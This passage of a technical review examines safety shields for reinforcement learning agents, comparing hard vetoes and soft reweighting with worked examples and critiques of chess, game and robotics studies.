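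*A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* describes another option, *Chebychev scalarization*, which can reach every efficient choice. Each move's score is the larger of its shortfalls in confidence and risk from an ideal, here a confidence of 0.40 and a risk of 0.02, and the move with the lowest score is played. If a point of risk counts twice as much as a point of confidence, C falls short by 0.25 in confidence and by 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 in risk, so its score is 0.25. B scores 0.36, E scores 0.35, and A and D score far higher, so this rule plays C.

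Missing C does little harm in a single position, since B and E are reasonable moves. The bigger problem is that α is hard to tune, because the agent jumps from a move with 2% risk to one with 20% risk as α passes 0.42. A risk threshold is easier to interpret, provided the risk estimates are calibrated.

*ParetoChat* reports a practical case of the same difficulty. A user assigning orders to couriers wanted the shortest possible delivery delays. Raising the weight on delays from 0.8 to 0.9 cut total delays only from 288 to 285 minutes, while the couriers' travel time to pickups rose from 633 to 668 minutes.

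### Results against Stockfish

Rajendran and colleagues evaluated each method over 100 games against Stockfish. Greedy imitation always plays the move predictor's top-ranked move. Action pruning discards the moves that a safety filter flags and picks one of the rest at random, regardless of confidence. SafeDAgger uses a safety policy to determine when to consult the oracle. The researchers tested a greedy version of it and one that considers the top five moves.

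| Method | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 36.8% |
| SafeDAgger, top 5 | 28.8% |
| Action pruning | 27.6% |
| Greedy imitation | 26.3% |
| OGSS, top 5 | 25.3% |
| SafeDAgger, greedy | 24.5% |
| OGSS, weighted sum (α = 0.6) | 24.3% |
| OGSS, top 3 | 24.1% |
| OGSS, threshold rule | 24.1% |

The paper reports significance tests for two of these differences. The top-5 version of OGSS blundered significantly less than the top-5 version of SafeDAgger, but the difference between the threshold rule and greedy SafeDAgger was not significant. Greedy SafeDAgger also made slightly more moves the paper counts as good, 63.2% against 60.4%. Still, the threshold rule roughly matched it without relying on an oracle during play, which the design was meant to avoid.

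The most important comparison for the shield is with greedy imitation, which uses the same kind of move predictor without any protection. The threshold rule lowers the blunder rate by 2.2 percentage points, about 8% of the greedy rate. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap, though overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. The OGSS rules have margins of error between 1.0 and 1.4 points. If greedy play has a similar margin, the 2.2-point gap would pass an ordinary significance test, but the top-5 rule's 1.0-point gap would not. The threshold, top-3 and weighted-sum rules are within 0.3 points of each other, so the results don't establish which is safest.

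Even with the best rule, the agent blundered on nearly one move in four. In a 40-move game, that is 9.6 blunders instead of 10.5. The paper doesn't report how many games any method won or drew, but an agent that blunders this often would presumably lose almost every game against Stockfish at full strength. Making about one fewer blunder per game may therefore have changed few results, if any.

Many of the blunders probably came after the game was already lost. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* excluded lost positions from its analysis because no move can make their result worse, but a centipawn threshold still counts mistakes in them. Preventing the first serious mistake would help much more than preventing the ninth, but the blunder rate counts both equally.

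Each method also played its own games and so faced different positions. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, the difficulty of a position predicted human errors much better than the player's skill or the time available did. One simple measure of difficulty is how many of the legal moves are blunders. A method that tends to reach quiet positions will blunder less, even if it chooses moves no better than the other methods do. Steering towards quiet positions might be a real benefit of shielding or an accident of a few openings. Testing every method on the same positions would separate the quality of its choices from the difficulty of the positions it reaches.

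### Fewer blunders, weaker ordinary moves

Rajendran and colleagues also report the median centipawn drop across moves, to capture the smaller losses that the blunder rate leaves out.

| OGSS rule | Blunder rate | Good moves | Median centipawn drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 24.1% | 60.4% | 24.4 |
| Top 3 | 24.1% | 59.9% | 26.2 |
| Top 5 | 25.3% | 59.8% | 34.8 |
| Weighted sum (α = 0.6) | 24.3% | 54.0% | 43.9 |

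The weighted sum had by far the worst median, worse than that of greedy play without a shield. It avoided some large mistakes but introduced many small ones.

The scale of the confidence values may be partly responsible. In a quiet position with many reasonable moves, the move predictor spreads its probability widely, and its top move may have a confidence of only 0.12. A move with a confidence of 0.01 is then only 0.11 lower. At α = 0.6, an estimated risk 17 points lower is enough to offset that gap, so the agent plays a move that strong players would almost never choose. The threshold rule would play such a move only if every move with higher confidence were above the limit.

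Raising α produced stronger moves but more blunders. The paper's chart of this trade-off has axes running from 21% to 26% for the blunder rate and from 30 to 50 for the median drop. Rajendran and colleagues picked α = 0.6 to balance the two measures. The threshold rule had the lowest blunder rate in the results table, but the rate at α = 0.6 was within 0.3 percentage points of it, so a lower α probably gave fewer blunders than any method in the table.

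Raising K from three candidates to five can only lower the predicted risk of the chosen move, because the rule takes the minimum over a larger set. Yet the measured blunder rate rose from 24.1% to 25.3%. A difference this small could be chance, but it would also be expected if the two extra candidates were sometimes chosen because the predictor had underestimated their risk. The median drop rose from 26.2 to 34.8, which is more than the margins of error, so relying more on the risk estimate made ordinary moves worse.

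This is hard to reconcile with the chart for α, where giving more weight to risk did reduce blunders. Knowing the blunder predictor's accuracy would help, but the paper doesn't report it. For comparison, the best network in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* predicted human blunders with 71.7% accuracy on a test set where guessing would score 50%. Without the players' ratings and similar information, it reached 67.7%.

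A rough calculation suggests that OGSS should have blundered less often if its blunder predictor was right 71.7% of the time. Suppose that accuracy held for both blunders and safe moves, and the agent's favourite move was a blunder 26.3% of the time. The shield would then reject about 40% of the favourites, and the blunders it missed would make up only 7.4% of all moves. For the overall blunder rate to be 24.1%, 42% of the replacement moves would have to be blunders, which is worse than random sampling. The predictor was probably less accurate than this on the moves the agent favoured, or the fallback let many rejected moves through.

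### What the exploration ratio measures

The paper's main claim is that OGSS lets an agent explore more without blundering more. The evidence is the *exploration ratio*, which measures how many moves a method considers at each turn, averaged over the game. The top-5 rule has a ratio of 0.41, the top-3 rule 0.30 and the weighted sum 0.12. The paper gives the threshold rule a ratio of 0.34, compared with 0.11 for greedy SafeDAgger. (It also describes the top-3 rule's ratio as higher than the threshold rule's, which contradicts these figures.)

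All three OGSS rules are deterministic once training has finished, so the agent always plays the same move in a given position. The top-5 rule examines five moves there but always rejects the same four. Considering moves without ever playing them isn't exploration in the sense used in reinforcement learning.

A better measure of exploration would be how often the agent plays something other than its top-ranked move, or how many different positions its games reach. The top-K rule passes over the top-ranked move whenever another candidate has a lower estimated risk, so its play probably differs noticeably from greedy play, but the exploration ratio doesn't show by how much.

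Rajendran and colleagues also argue that OGSS scales better than action pruning, which has to estimate the risk of every available move. The top-5 rule needs only five estimates, and the threshold rule can check moves in order of confidence and stop at the first one that passes. The reduction is small in chess, where a typical position has a few dozen legal moves, but it would matter more for an agent with thousands of options.

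### Confidence and risk together

Comparing four of the methods lets us estimate how much each predictor contributes, assuming that action pruning used the same blunder predictor as OGSS, as the paper's description suggests.

| Choice of move | Without a risk filter | With a risk filter |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 36.8% | 27.6% |
| By highest confidence | 26.3% | 24.1% |

Compared with random sampling, confidence alone lowers the blunder rate by 10.5 percentage points, and the risk filter alone lowers it by 9.2. Using both gives the lowest rate, 24.1%, but the combined reduction is smaller than the sum of the two. The filter removes a quarter of the blunders from random play. If it had also removed a quarter of the blunders from greedy play, the rate would have fallen to 19.7%.

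The two models evidently catch many of the same mistakes. An imitator already avoids most moves that leave a queen where the opponent can take it. Its remaining blunders resemble good moves, and a second model that doesn't search ahead also has trouble recognizing them.

A separate risk model can still add something that a move predictor lacks. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* found that networks trained specifically on blunders predicted human blunders far better than its move-prediction networks did.

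The risk estimate seems to help most when the agent doesn't always play its top-ranked move. Of the two top-5 methods, only OGSS compares the risks of the five candidates. Choosing the least risky one lowered the blunder rate from 28.8% to 25.3%, a 12% relative reduction. This is the only advantage of OGSS that a reported test supports.

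## When is a soft shield safer than a hard one?

In the games against Stockfish, the veto and the weighted sum had almost the same blunder rate, so the chess study doesn't show which kind of rule is safer. The five-move example is more revealing because we can assume the true risks. Suppose move A, the base policy's favourite, always loses. Without a shield, the agent plays it 40% of the time. With a shield, how often the agent plays A depends on the risk model's prediction for that move.

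| Estimated risk of A | Veto above 0.3 | Conditioning | Exponential, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| 0.31 | 0% | 36% | 24% |
| 0.29 | 44% | 37% | 26% |

When the losing move A has an estimated risk of 0.9, which is close to the truth, the veto removes it completely, while conditioning still plays it 7.6% of the time. When the estimate is 0.29, the veto allows A but still removes move D, whose estimated risk is 0.35, and A gains part of D's probability. The agent then plays A 44% of the time, more often than with no shield. Conditioning also does badly, playing A 37% of the time, but that is no worse than having no shield.

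So a veto is safer when the risk estimates are good, but less safe than a soft shield when an error puts a dangerous move below the threshold. Which is safer overall depends on how often such errors occur. Suppose the risk model gives a losing move an estimate of 0.29 in a fraction p of positions and 0.9 in the rest. The veto then plays the losing move with probability 0.444p, and conditioning plays it with probability 0.076(1 − p) + 0.367p. Conditioning is safer than the veto only if p exceeds about 50%, and a risk model that wrong so often would be terrible. The exponential rule with λ = 5 is safer than the veto once p exceeds about 8%.

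These break-even points come from invented numbers, but the trade-off is general. A soft shield leaves a small chance of disaster in every position, but makes disaster less likely than a hard shield does when the risk model fails. Conditioning is too mild for that trade-off to be worthwhile here. A stricter soft rule can be worthwhile with a mediocre risk model, though not with a very good one.

Overestimating risk can also make a veto less safe. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that an inaccurate hard shield can discard the best of the safe moves. For example, if the risk model rated C and E, the two safest moves, at 0.31, the veto would remove both and leave only B. The agent's true expected risk, calculated from the original figures, would rise from 0.152 to 0.20.

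### Deriving the threshold from the stakes

The threshold of 0.3 has had no justification so far. Rajendran and colleagues leave the threshold for the user to define, and they chose this value for their experiments without deriving it from how much harm a blunder does.

A designer who knows the stakes can do better. Compare a risky move with a safe alternative. Let b be the benefit of the risky move over the alternative, L the loss if it goes wrong, and r the probability that it does. The move is worth playing only if b is greater than r · L. The shield should therefore forbid it when

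r > b / L.

Suppose a blunder costs 300 centipawns on average and the risky move is otherwise 30 centipawns better than the safe one. The threshold should be 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 would suit a move that gains 90 centipawns, which is a lot for a single move in an ordinary position. (If the agent gets the benefit only when the move goes well, the threshold becomes b / (b + L), or 0.09 in this example.)

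The formula also shows that one threshold does not suit every case, because the ratio of benefit to loss varies with the move and the position. A player who is ten pawns ahead loses little by giving one back, so the threshold could be much higher than in a level game.

When the stakes are very high, the risk threshold becomes tiny. If a shortcut saves a delivery drone $1 and a crash costs $10,000, the shield should forbid the shortcut at any risk above 0.01%. That is an average of one crash in 10,000 flights, so a learned risk model would need a very large number of examples to distinguish it from a risk of 0.1%. Soft reweighting doesn't help, because it barely changes the odds between two moves whose risks are both small. The designer here needs either a model of the environment that rules out the danger or a policy of avoiding shortcuts.

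Deriving the threshold also shows why the veto's sudden jump is less of a problem. The benefit and the expected loss are equal at the threshold, so it hardly matters whether the shield permits a move whose true risk is close to it. With L = 300 and a threshold of 0.1, wrongly permitting a move with a true risk of 0.11 gives up 3 centipawns on average, while wrongly permitting a move that always loses gives up 270. Large errors therefore matter most, and a smooth rule reduces the damage from them only if it is also fairly strict.

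The exponential rule makes a similar trade without asking for the benefit of each move. It makes move a more likely than move a′ when

ln(π(a) / π(a′)) > λ · (r(a) − r(a′)).

The left side measures how strongly the base policy prefers a and stands in for the benefit, while λ stands in for the loss. Using preference in place of benefit is reasonable if the designer can't measure benefits but trusts the policy's preferences. If the policy is overconfident, the shield will overestimate the benefit.

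The designer often has only a range for a move's risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a move whose risk is between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper end and blocks the move, while an optimistic one uses the lower end and allows it. Conditioning multiplies the move's probability by 0.7 at the upper end or 0.9 at the lower end before rescaling, so the choice matters less. When the possible loss is very large, though, that insensitivity is a drawback, and the cautious veto is the better choice.

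### Soft and hard shields in three games

Yang and colleagues tested their probabilistic logic shield, which uses the conditioning formula, against a hard shield that rejects the agent's moves until it proposes an acceptable one. They used three games, each in two versions. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid and must stay out of stationary fires. In Pacman, moving ghosts replace the fires. In Car Racing, a car must complete a lap without driving onto the grass. Every agent trained for 600,000 steps, and the results are averages over five random seeds. They counted violations from the start of training, so the figures measure safety during learning as well as the safety of the finished policy.

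Both shields received the same rules and sensor readings. In one set of runs the readings were perfect. In another they came from neural networks with over 99% accuracy, and the hard shield had to round them to yes or no. Yang and colleagues report that the soft-shielded agent committed 25.7% fewer violations than the hard-shielded one with perfect sensors and 24.5% fewer with noisy ones. These percentages seem to be points on a normalised scale, not relative reductions, because the results table shows the average over the six tasks with perfect sensors falling from 0.58 with the hard shield to 0.34 with the soft one.

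The soft shield's advantage here may not come from the shield alone, because the soft-shielded agent also trained with a safety loss, an extra term that penalises unsafe policies. Yang and colleagues also ran the soft shield without this term. The table gives normalised violations with noisy sensors (lower is safer).

| Task | No shield | Hard shield | Soft shield, no safety loss | Soft shield with safety loss |
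|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Stars, moves with random outcomes | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Without the safety loss, the soft shield was less safe than the hard one in both versions of Stars but safer in the other four tasks. The easier version of Stars is the clearest case. The fires don't move, the agent's moves always work as intended, and the sensors are nearly always right, so the shield can estimate risk very accurately, which favours a veto. The soft-shielded agent took more risk there but also earned much more, with a normalised return of 0.95 against 0.61 for the hard-shielded agent.

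In Car Racing, by contrast, the hard-shielded agent committed 18% more violations than an agent with no shield, even with perfect sensors (again apparently percentage points, since the averages are 0.755 and 0.575). The sensors detect grass in front of the car and on either side, but not the car's inertia, which depends on its speed and the friction of the road. A fast car can therefore slide onto the grass after a move that the rules rate as safe. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent in this position has to act a little unsafely to learn, which a shield that relies completely on the sensors prevents.

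The rules also don't use the front sensor. They forbid accelerating or turning towards the grass when there is grass on exactly one side, but if the only grass is straight ahead, accelerating counts as safe. The shield can therefore miss a danger even with "perfect sensors", which only means that the readings are accurate.

I doubt that this fully explains the soft shield's advantage, because with perfect sensors it should forbid exactly the same moves.

 

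With perfect sensors, every reading is 0 or 1. The rules for Pacman and Car Racing contain no probabilities, so each move also gets a safety of 0 or 1, and conditioning becomes a veto. Any difference between the agents must then come from their training. These two games account for nearly nine-tenths of the total gap with perfect sensors, so most of the 25.7% is weak evidence about soft shields themselves.

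Two further details weaken the comparison. For each task, Yang and colleagues tried five weights for the safety loss and chose the one that gave the fewest violations, while the plain hard shield had no setting to tune. The Car Racing results also look noisy. The researchers tried a hard shield that accepts any move with probability ε, and on the curlier track its violations were 0.86, 0.57, 0.95 and 0.45 for ε values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Chance seems the most likely reason for these swings, even though each figure is an average over five seeds.

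### Changing only the selection rule

Kwon and colleagues ran a cleaner test in their work on Latent Q-Barrier Shielding. They trained one agent and one predictor of future cost, froze both, and compared a soft and a hard way of using the predictions. The agent adapts to a new task by taking its earlier episodes as input, without further training.

Let B be what remains of the agent's cost budget and Q(a) the predicted future cost of move a, for which the shield uses the highest of four networks' predictions. The soft shield gives each candidate move the weight

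w(a) = ρ(a) · exp(−max(0, Q(a) − B))

and then rescales the weights to add up to one. If the agent can list all its moves, ρ(a) is the base policy's probability for a. In continuous control there are infinitely many moves, so the shield draws eight candidates from the base policy and sets ρ(a) to 1, because the draw already reflects the policy's preferences.

With 10 units of budget left, the soft version keeps a candidate's full weight if its predicted cost is 8, 13.5% of the weight if the cost is 12, and 0.7% if the cost is 15. The hard version removes every candidate whose predicted cost exceeds the budget. In the experiments, both versions first multiplied the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, so even the hard version allowed a moderate predicted overrun.

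Kwon and colleagues used five simulated environments. SafeDarkRoom is a grid on which the agent sees only its own position and has to find out from rewards and costs where the goal and the hazards are. SafetyPoint and SafetyCar pose a similar problem for simulated robots. In these three, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and near the edges during testing. The other two, HalfCheetah and Ant, are running robots, which the researchers tested at target speeds not used in training.

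The soft and hard shields performed similarly in most environments. In SafeDarkRoom, the hard shield had a slightly lower cost and a slightly lower return. The main exception was HalfCheetah, where the hard shield earned a higher return at a higher cost. The soft shield was very cautious there. Compared with the unshielded agent, it cut the average cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but it also cut the return from 253 to 154.

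Kwon and colleagues suggest that prediction errors can make a veto the less safe option, because a small error can flip a candidate between permitted and forbidden. HalfCheetah had the largest error in predicting the agent's next internal state, about five times that of any other environment. This explanation fits the threshold calculation, but the evidence for it is thin. The shield doesn't use those state predictions when it chooses a move, and the errors changed the predicted cost less in HalfCheetah than in the other four environments.

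Another of their checks, which may be more relevant, tests whether the predicted cost of a move is at least as high as the cost of the next step plus the discounted prediction for what follows. This held on only 70.5% of steps in HalfCheetah, the lowest share of the five. Predictions that are too low would let high-cost moves through a veto. But the check held on only 72.2% of steps in SafeDarkRoom, where the hard shield did not raise the cost, so the cause remains uncertain.

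The similarity of the two shields elsewhere is not very surprising, because both leave a candidate alone if it fits the budget and differ only in how they treat an overrun. A large predicted overrun has almost the same result under either shield, unless every candidate overruns. They differ mainly on small overruns, where the soft rule is lenient and an overrun of 0.1 reduces a candidate's weight by only about 10%. That leniency could contribute to the soft shield's violations of near-zero budgets, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to small prediction errors.

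### When no move is permitted

A veto needs a rule for positions in which it would forbid every move. The classical shield avoids such positions by keeping the agent inside the winning region, but a shield with a fixed limit on risk may not. Brorholt and colleagues' shield permits a move if the chance of a violation over a set number of steps stays below the limit, assuming that the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards. It doesn't track risks the agent has already taken. A permitted move can therefore turn out badly and leave the agent in a state where no move meets the limit.

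Their shield then permits every move whose risk is within a margin κ of the safest one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar fallback. Its theory assumes that a sufficiently safe move always exists, so the fallback applies in exactly the states the theory does not cover.

The choice of fallback makes a big difference. In the riskier version of the five-move example, moves A to E have risks of 0.90, 0.50, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.32, so none passes a threshold of 0.3.

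| Rule | Moves the agent may play | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Play the favourite, as in the chess study | A | 0.90 |
| Conditioning | All five | 0.52 |
| Exponential, λ = 5 | All five | 0.48 |
| At most twice the lowest risk | B, C, E | 0.45 |
| Within 0.1 of the lowest risk | C, E | 0.38 |
| Lowest risk only | E | 0.32 |

Here both soft shields are far safer than the chess study's veto, but only because of the veto's fallback. A veto that falls back on the lowest-risk move, like the hard version of Kwon and colleagues, is safer than either soft shield. The soft shields have the advantage of needing no special case, except that conditioning divides by zero if every move has an estimated risk of exactly 1.

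The rule that allows moves with up to twice the lowest risk is the δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues with δ = 0.5. It always permits at least one move, but Heck and colleagues stress that shields of this kind do not guarantee safety.

Even with a margin around the safest move, the shield can become stricter when the position gets slightly safer. When the estimate for E is 0.32, the agent can also play C and would do so three times out of four. If the estimate fell to 0.29, E would pass the ordinary threshold and become the only permitted move. The fallback in the chess study produces the same kind of jump, but a much larger one.

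*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* instead hands control to a default policy when the safe set is empty. For a slow delivery robot, the default could be to stop. Chess has no equivalent, because a player has to move and every move changes the position. The closest substitute would be to consult Stockfish for that one move. If empty safe sets are rare, this would require few Stockfish calls, but it would give up the independence from the oracle that Rajendran and colleagues wanted.

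### Accepting, correcting or taking over

A shield can also match the size of its intervention to the danger. For their Chalmers master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) built a shield for simulated robots. It accepts low-risk actions, makes small corrections to moderately risky ones, and lets a separate recovery policy take over when a collision is close.

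Two estimates guide the shield. One is the risk of a collision, and the other is a cost that builds up as the robot gets close to an obstacle while heading towards it. If the robot isn't moving towards the nearest obstacle, the shield accepts the action. The recovery policy takes over only if the collision risk is high and the obstacle is very near. Otherwise, the shield considers a correction in any of these cases:

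- the collision risk is high;
- the collision risk is moderate and the proximity cost is high;
- the two networks that estimate the collision risk disagree.

The shield searches for a correction among actions close to the proposed one. It makes the change only if the estimated collision risk falls by a minimum amount, and otherwise keeps the original action. Chen and Nan call this soft correction, although it replaces the action outright instead of reweighting probabilities. It is soft in the sense that the replacement stays close to the robot's original action.

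They tested each response separately in two simulated mazes. Each figure is the share of episodes with at least one collision, averaged over three seeds.

| Shield | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Correction only | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Takeover only | 41.7% | 51.0% |
| Both | 30.7% | 40.3% |

The combination was the safest in both mazes, and the robot's success rate in reaching its goal changed by only about one percentage point. Takeover worked better than correction in the medium maze and worse in the large one. Chen and Nan suggest that the large maze has longer stretches of moderate risk, which give early corrections more time to work.

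A robot arm that had to lift an object over a wall showed a similar pattern. Takeover alone reduced the share of time in collision from 26.8% to 3.3%. Adding corrections reduced it to 0.5% and also cut takeovers from 12.6 to 10.8 per episode, presumably because the arm got into fewer emergencies.

On the same task, Recovery RL, an existing method that switches to a recovery policy at a single risk threshold, did poorly. At the threshold used in training, it collided in only 6% of episodes but never completed the task. At the best of the other thresholds tried, it completed the task in 92% of episodes but collided in 97.3%. The full graded shield completed the task in 95.3% of episodes and collided in 13.3%.

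The single threshold is probably not the only cause, because Chen and Nan's takeover-only version also completed the task 95.3% of the time. Its recovery policy adjusts the proposed action instead of replacing it with an unrelated one, and it intervenes only near an obstacle. Those features probably matter at least as much as the number of responses. The arm results come from one training run per method, so the smaller differences between versions could be due to chance.

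Chess moves are discrete, so a shield cannot correct a capture slightly. A graded shield could instead accept the policy's favourite move when its predicted risk is low, choose the least risky of the top three when the risk is moderate, and consult Stockfish when all three look dangerous. The thresholds between these responses could depend on the stakes, including the compute a Stockfish query requires.

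## What does a shield do to the agent's learning?

The chess study added its shield to an already trained move predictor, so the shield changed what the agent played but not what it had learned. A shield that is active during reinforcement learning also determines which moves the agent experiences. This protects the agent while it is still bad at its task and often speeds up learning, but the agent may play dangerously without the shield.

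### Punishing or crediting a replaced move

Suppose a drone can fly through a narrow gap (move A), which ends in a crash, or around the building (move B), which earns a reward of 1. The agent proposes A, the shield substitutes B, and the drone arrives safely. The learning algorithm then has to credit the reward to A or B.

Alshiekh and colleagues always credit B, the move the drone made. They describe two options for A, either punishing it with a negative reward or giving it the same reward as B. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways to record a replaced move, some of which record only one of the two moves. The table applies these four to the drone, followed by the option of crediting both moves. Both values start at zero, and the agent has so far proposed only A.

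| What the learner records | Value of A | Value of B | Move it then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| A, with the reward minus a penalty of 2 | −1 | 0 | B |
| B, with the reward | 0 | 1 | B |
| A with the penalty, and B with the reward | −1 | 1 | B |
| A and B, both with the reward | 1 | 1 | Either |

Crediting A is harmless while the shield works, because proposing A always leads to B, but the agent never learns to avoid A. Without the shield, the agent in the first row would crash every time, and the agent in the last row would crash half the time if it broke ties at random.

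Punishment teaches the agent to avoid the unsafe move A without any crashes, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe moves, so the shield has to stay on. The agent is punished only in states where it proposes an unsafe move. In states it has rarely visited, its estimate of A's value is little more than a guess.

With a pre-shield, the agent can't propose A, so it learns nothing about that move. This can cause problems even with the shield on. *Q-learning*, a common algorithm, estimates a move's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the best move in the next state. Suppose a network wrongly estimates that a forbidden move is worth 5, while the permitted moves in that state are worth at most 1. The agent would then be drawn to a state that looks valuable only because of a move it can never make, and no experience would correct the estimate.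 Krasowski and colleagues therefore consider only permitted moves when finding the best next move.

They also compared the four ways of recording a replaced move on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Recording the proposed move with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and it beat the average of the unshielded agents. Recording the executed move reduced performance when the shield had substituted a random safe move, but helped when it had substituted the closest safe move, which the agent was more likely to have chosen itself.

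The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, the network that estimates values, on the executed move as well as the proposed one. This is compatible with the quadrotor results if the algorithm is *off-policy*, which means it can learn from moves its current policy did not choose. Krasowski and colleagues prefer the penalty where possible and advise against recording the executed move unless the algorithm is off-policy. *On-policy* algorithms such as PPO assume that the current policy chose the moves, and a shield breaks that assumption.

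### The mismatch in policy-gradient learning

PPO is a *policy-gradient* method, which means it adjusts the policy's parameters directly, making a move more likely if it led to a high return and less likely if it led to a low one. The standard update follows the average of Ψ ∇ log π(a|s), where Ψ measures the return after move a and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to change the parameters to make that move more likely.

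With a hidden shield, the shielded policy π⁺ chooses the moves, but the algorithm updates the base policy π as if π had chosen them:

E over π⁺ of [ Σ Ψ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) ].

Yang and colleagues point out that a veto can prevent the agent from finding the best safe policy, even when the shield is always right. Off-policy learning converges only if the policy that gathers the data can play every move that the updated policy can play. A veto violates this condition because the base policy can still favour moves that the shield always blocks.

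A small invented example shows how learning can go wrong. The shield forbids move A and permits B and C, which lead to returns of −2 and −1, so the best safe policy always plays C. The base policy has one adjustable score per move and starts with equal probabilities. Because both permitted moves have negative returns, each update makes the move that was played less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to A. The agent never plays A, so no negative return ever lowers A's probability, and eventually the base policy proposes A almost every time.

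The shield then chooses between B and C according to the tiny probabilities they have left. These probabilities settle where the downward pushes on the two moves balance. Each play of B pushes it down twice as hard as each play of C pushes C down, so the agent ends up playing B one-third of the time and C two-thirds, and never learns to play C every time.

Most current algorithms reduce this problem by subtracting an estimate of the state's average return from Ψ. When the agent plays B and C equally often, the average is −1.5, so C counts as +0.5 and B as −0.5, and the update correctly favours C. The error from the mismatch would average out to zero if the estimate were exact, but the estimate is learned and can be inexact. PPO also limits each update by comparing old and new probabilities, and this comparison is wrong if it uses the base policy's probabilities. Krasowski and colleagues consider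 it unclear whether the gradient needs correcting in practice or whether a penalty for replaced moves is enough.

### Learning through the shield

The mismatch disappears if the algorithm updates the policy that actually chose the moves. Yang and colleagues do this by replacing π with π⁺ in the update:

E over π⁺ of [ Σ Ψ_t ∇ log π⁺(a_t|s_t) ].

The algorithm has to differentiate through the shield, which is impossible if the shield is a loop that rejects moves until one passes. With the conditioning formula it is straightforward:

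∇ log π⁺(a|s) = ∇ log π(a|s) − ∇ log P_π(safe|s).

The second term is the correction that the mismatched update leaves out. In the example, this correction cancels the drift towards A, and the agent learns to play C. A hard pre-shield can avoid the mismatch in the same way if the algorithm removes the forbidden moves before it computes the probabilities.

This update optimises the shielded policy for reward. When safety is uncertain, the base policy can therefore learn to prefer a high-reward but risky move so strongly that conditioning hardly lowers the move's probability.

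Yang and colleagues therefore add a *safety loss*, −log P_π⁺(safe|s), which is zero if the shielded policy is certainly safe and grows as it becomes more dangerous. For the self-driving car at the red light, whose shielded policy was safe with probability 0.763, the loss is 0.27. The full update is

E over π⁺ of [ Σ ( Ψ_t ∇ log π⁺(a_t|s_t) + α ∇ log P_π⁺(safe|s_t) ) ],

where α sets the weight of safety. (The paper prints a minus sign before α, which would suit a loss to be minimised. To maximise return and safety, the sign has to be plus.) Since the logic program rates every available move, the agent can learn that a move is dangerous without trying it.

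Yang and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if it has perfect safety information in all states, meaning that every move is known to be either completely safe or completely unsafe. The shielded policy then plays only safe moves, so the safety loss is always zero and the update becomes an ordinary policy gradient for π⁺. The proof relies on the standard policy gradient theorem, which for neural networks generally guarantees only a local optimum. It also doesn't cover noisy sensors, the case for which Yang and colleagues designed the soft shield. The base policy may still be unsafe without the shield, because it learns only to work well together with it.

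They tested each of the two terms by training agents with that term alone. The table shows normalised violations during training, averaged over the two versions of each game.

| Game | Sensors | Safety loss only | Shielded gradient only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | Perfect | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Stars | Noisy | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Pacman | Perfect | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Pacman | Noisy | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
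| Car Racing | Perfect | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Car Racing | Noisy | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With noisy sensors, using both terms was clearly safer in Stars and Car Racing, but the safety loss gave no benefit in Pacman. Too much weight on safety made the agent less safe. On the curlier race track with noisy sensors, raising α from 0.5 to 5 increased violations from 0.17 to 0.77 and cut the normalised return from 0.74 to 0.21.

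In Car Racing with perfect sensors, violations fell from 0.45 to 0.19 when the safety loss was added, although by the published formula it should have changed nothing. Every move there is rated either safe or unsafe, and braking is always safe, so the loss should be zero throughout. Either chance produced much of the difference or the code computed the loss differently, perhaps from the base policy. Either way, the table is weaker evidence for the combined method than it appears.

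### Convergence and speed with a hard shield

Alshiekh and colleagues treat a hard shield as part of the environment. A pre-shield turns the original Markov decision process into a new one, in which each state combines the environment's state with the shield's and unsafe moves are unavailable. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one, and finds the best policy the shield permits. That policy may be worse than the best safe policy if the shield's abstraction is crude.

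The agent generally has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank, the valve must keep each setting for three seconds, so at 50 litres the agent can sometimes close it and sometimes can't. An agent that sees only the level would find different moves permitted in what looks like the same state. For simple requirements that depend only on the current situation, such as not hitting a wall, the environment's state can be enough. A post-shield must also draw the replacement move from a fixed probability distribution when the agent's ranking contains no safe move.

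Later work relaxes the assumption of a fixed and exact shield. *RECREG* (2026) proves that Q-learning can converge to the best safe values even if the shield changes during learning, provided the shield's errors die out. *ProSh* (2025) studies a shield that relies on a learned estimate of future cost. If the estimate is never off by more than Δ, some shielded policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the cost limit d. However, the cost of a shielded policy is only guaranteed to stay below

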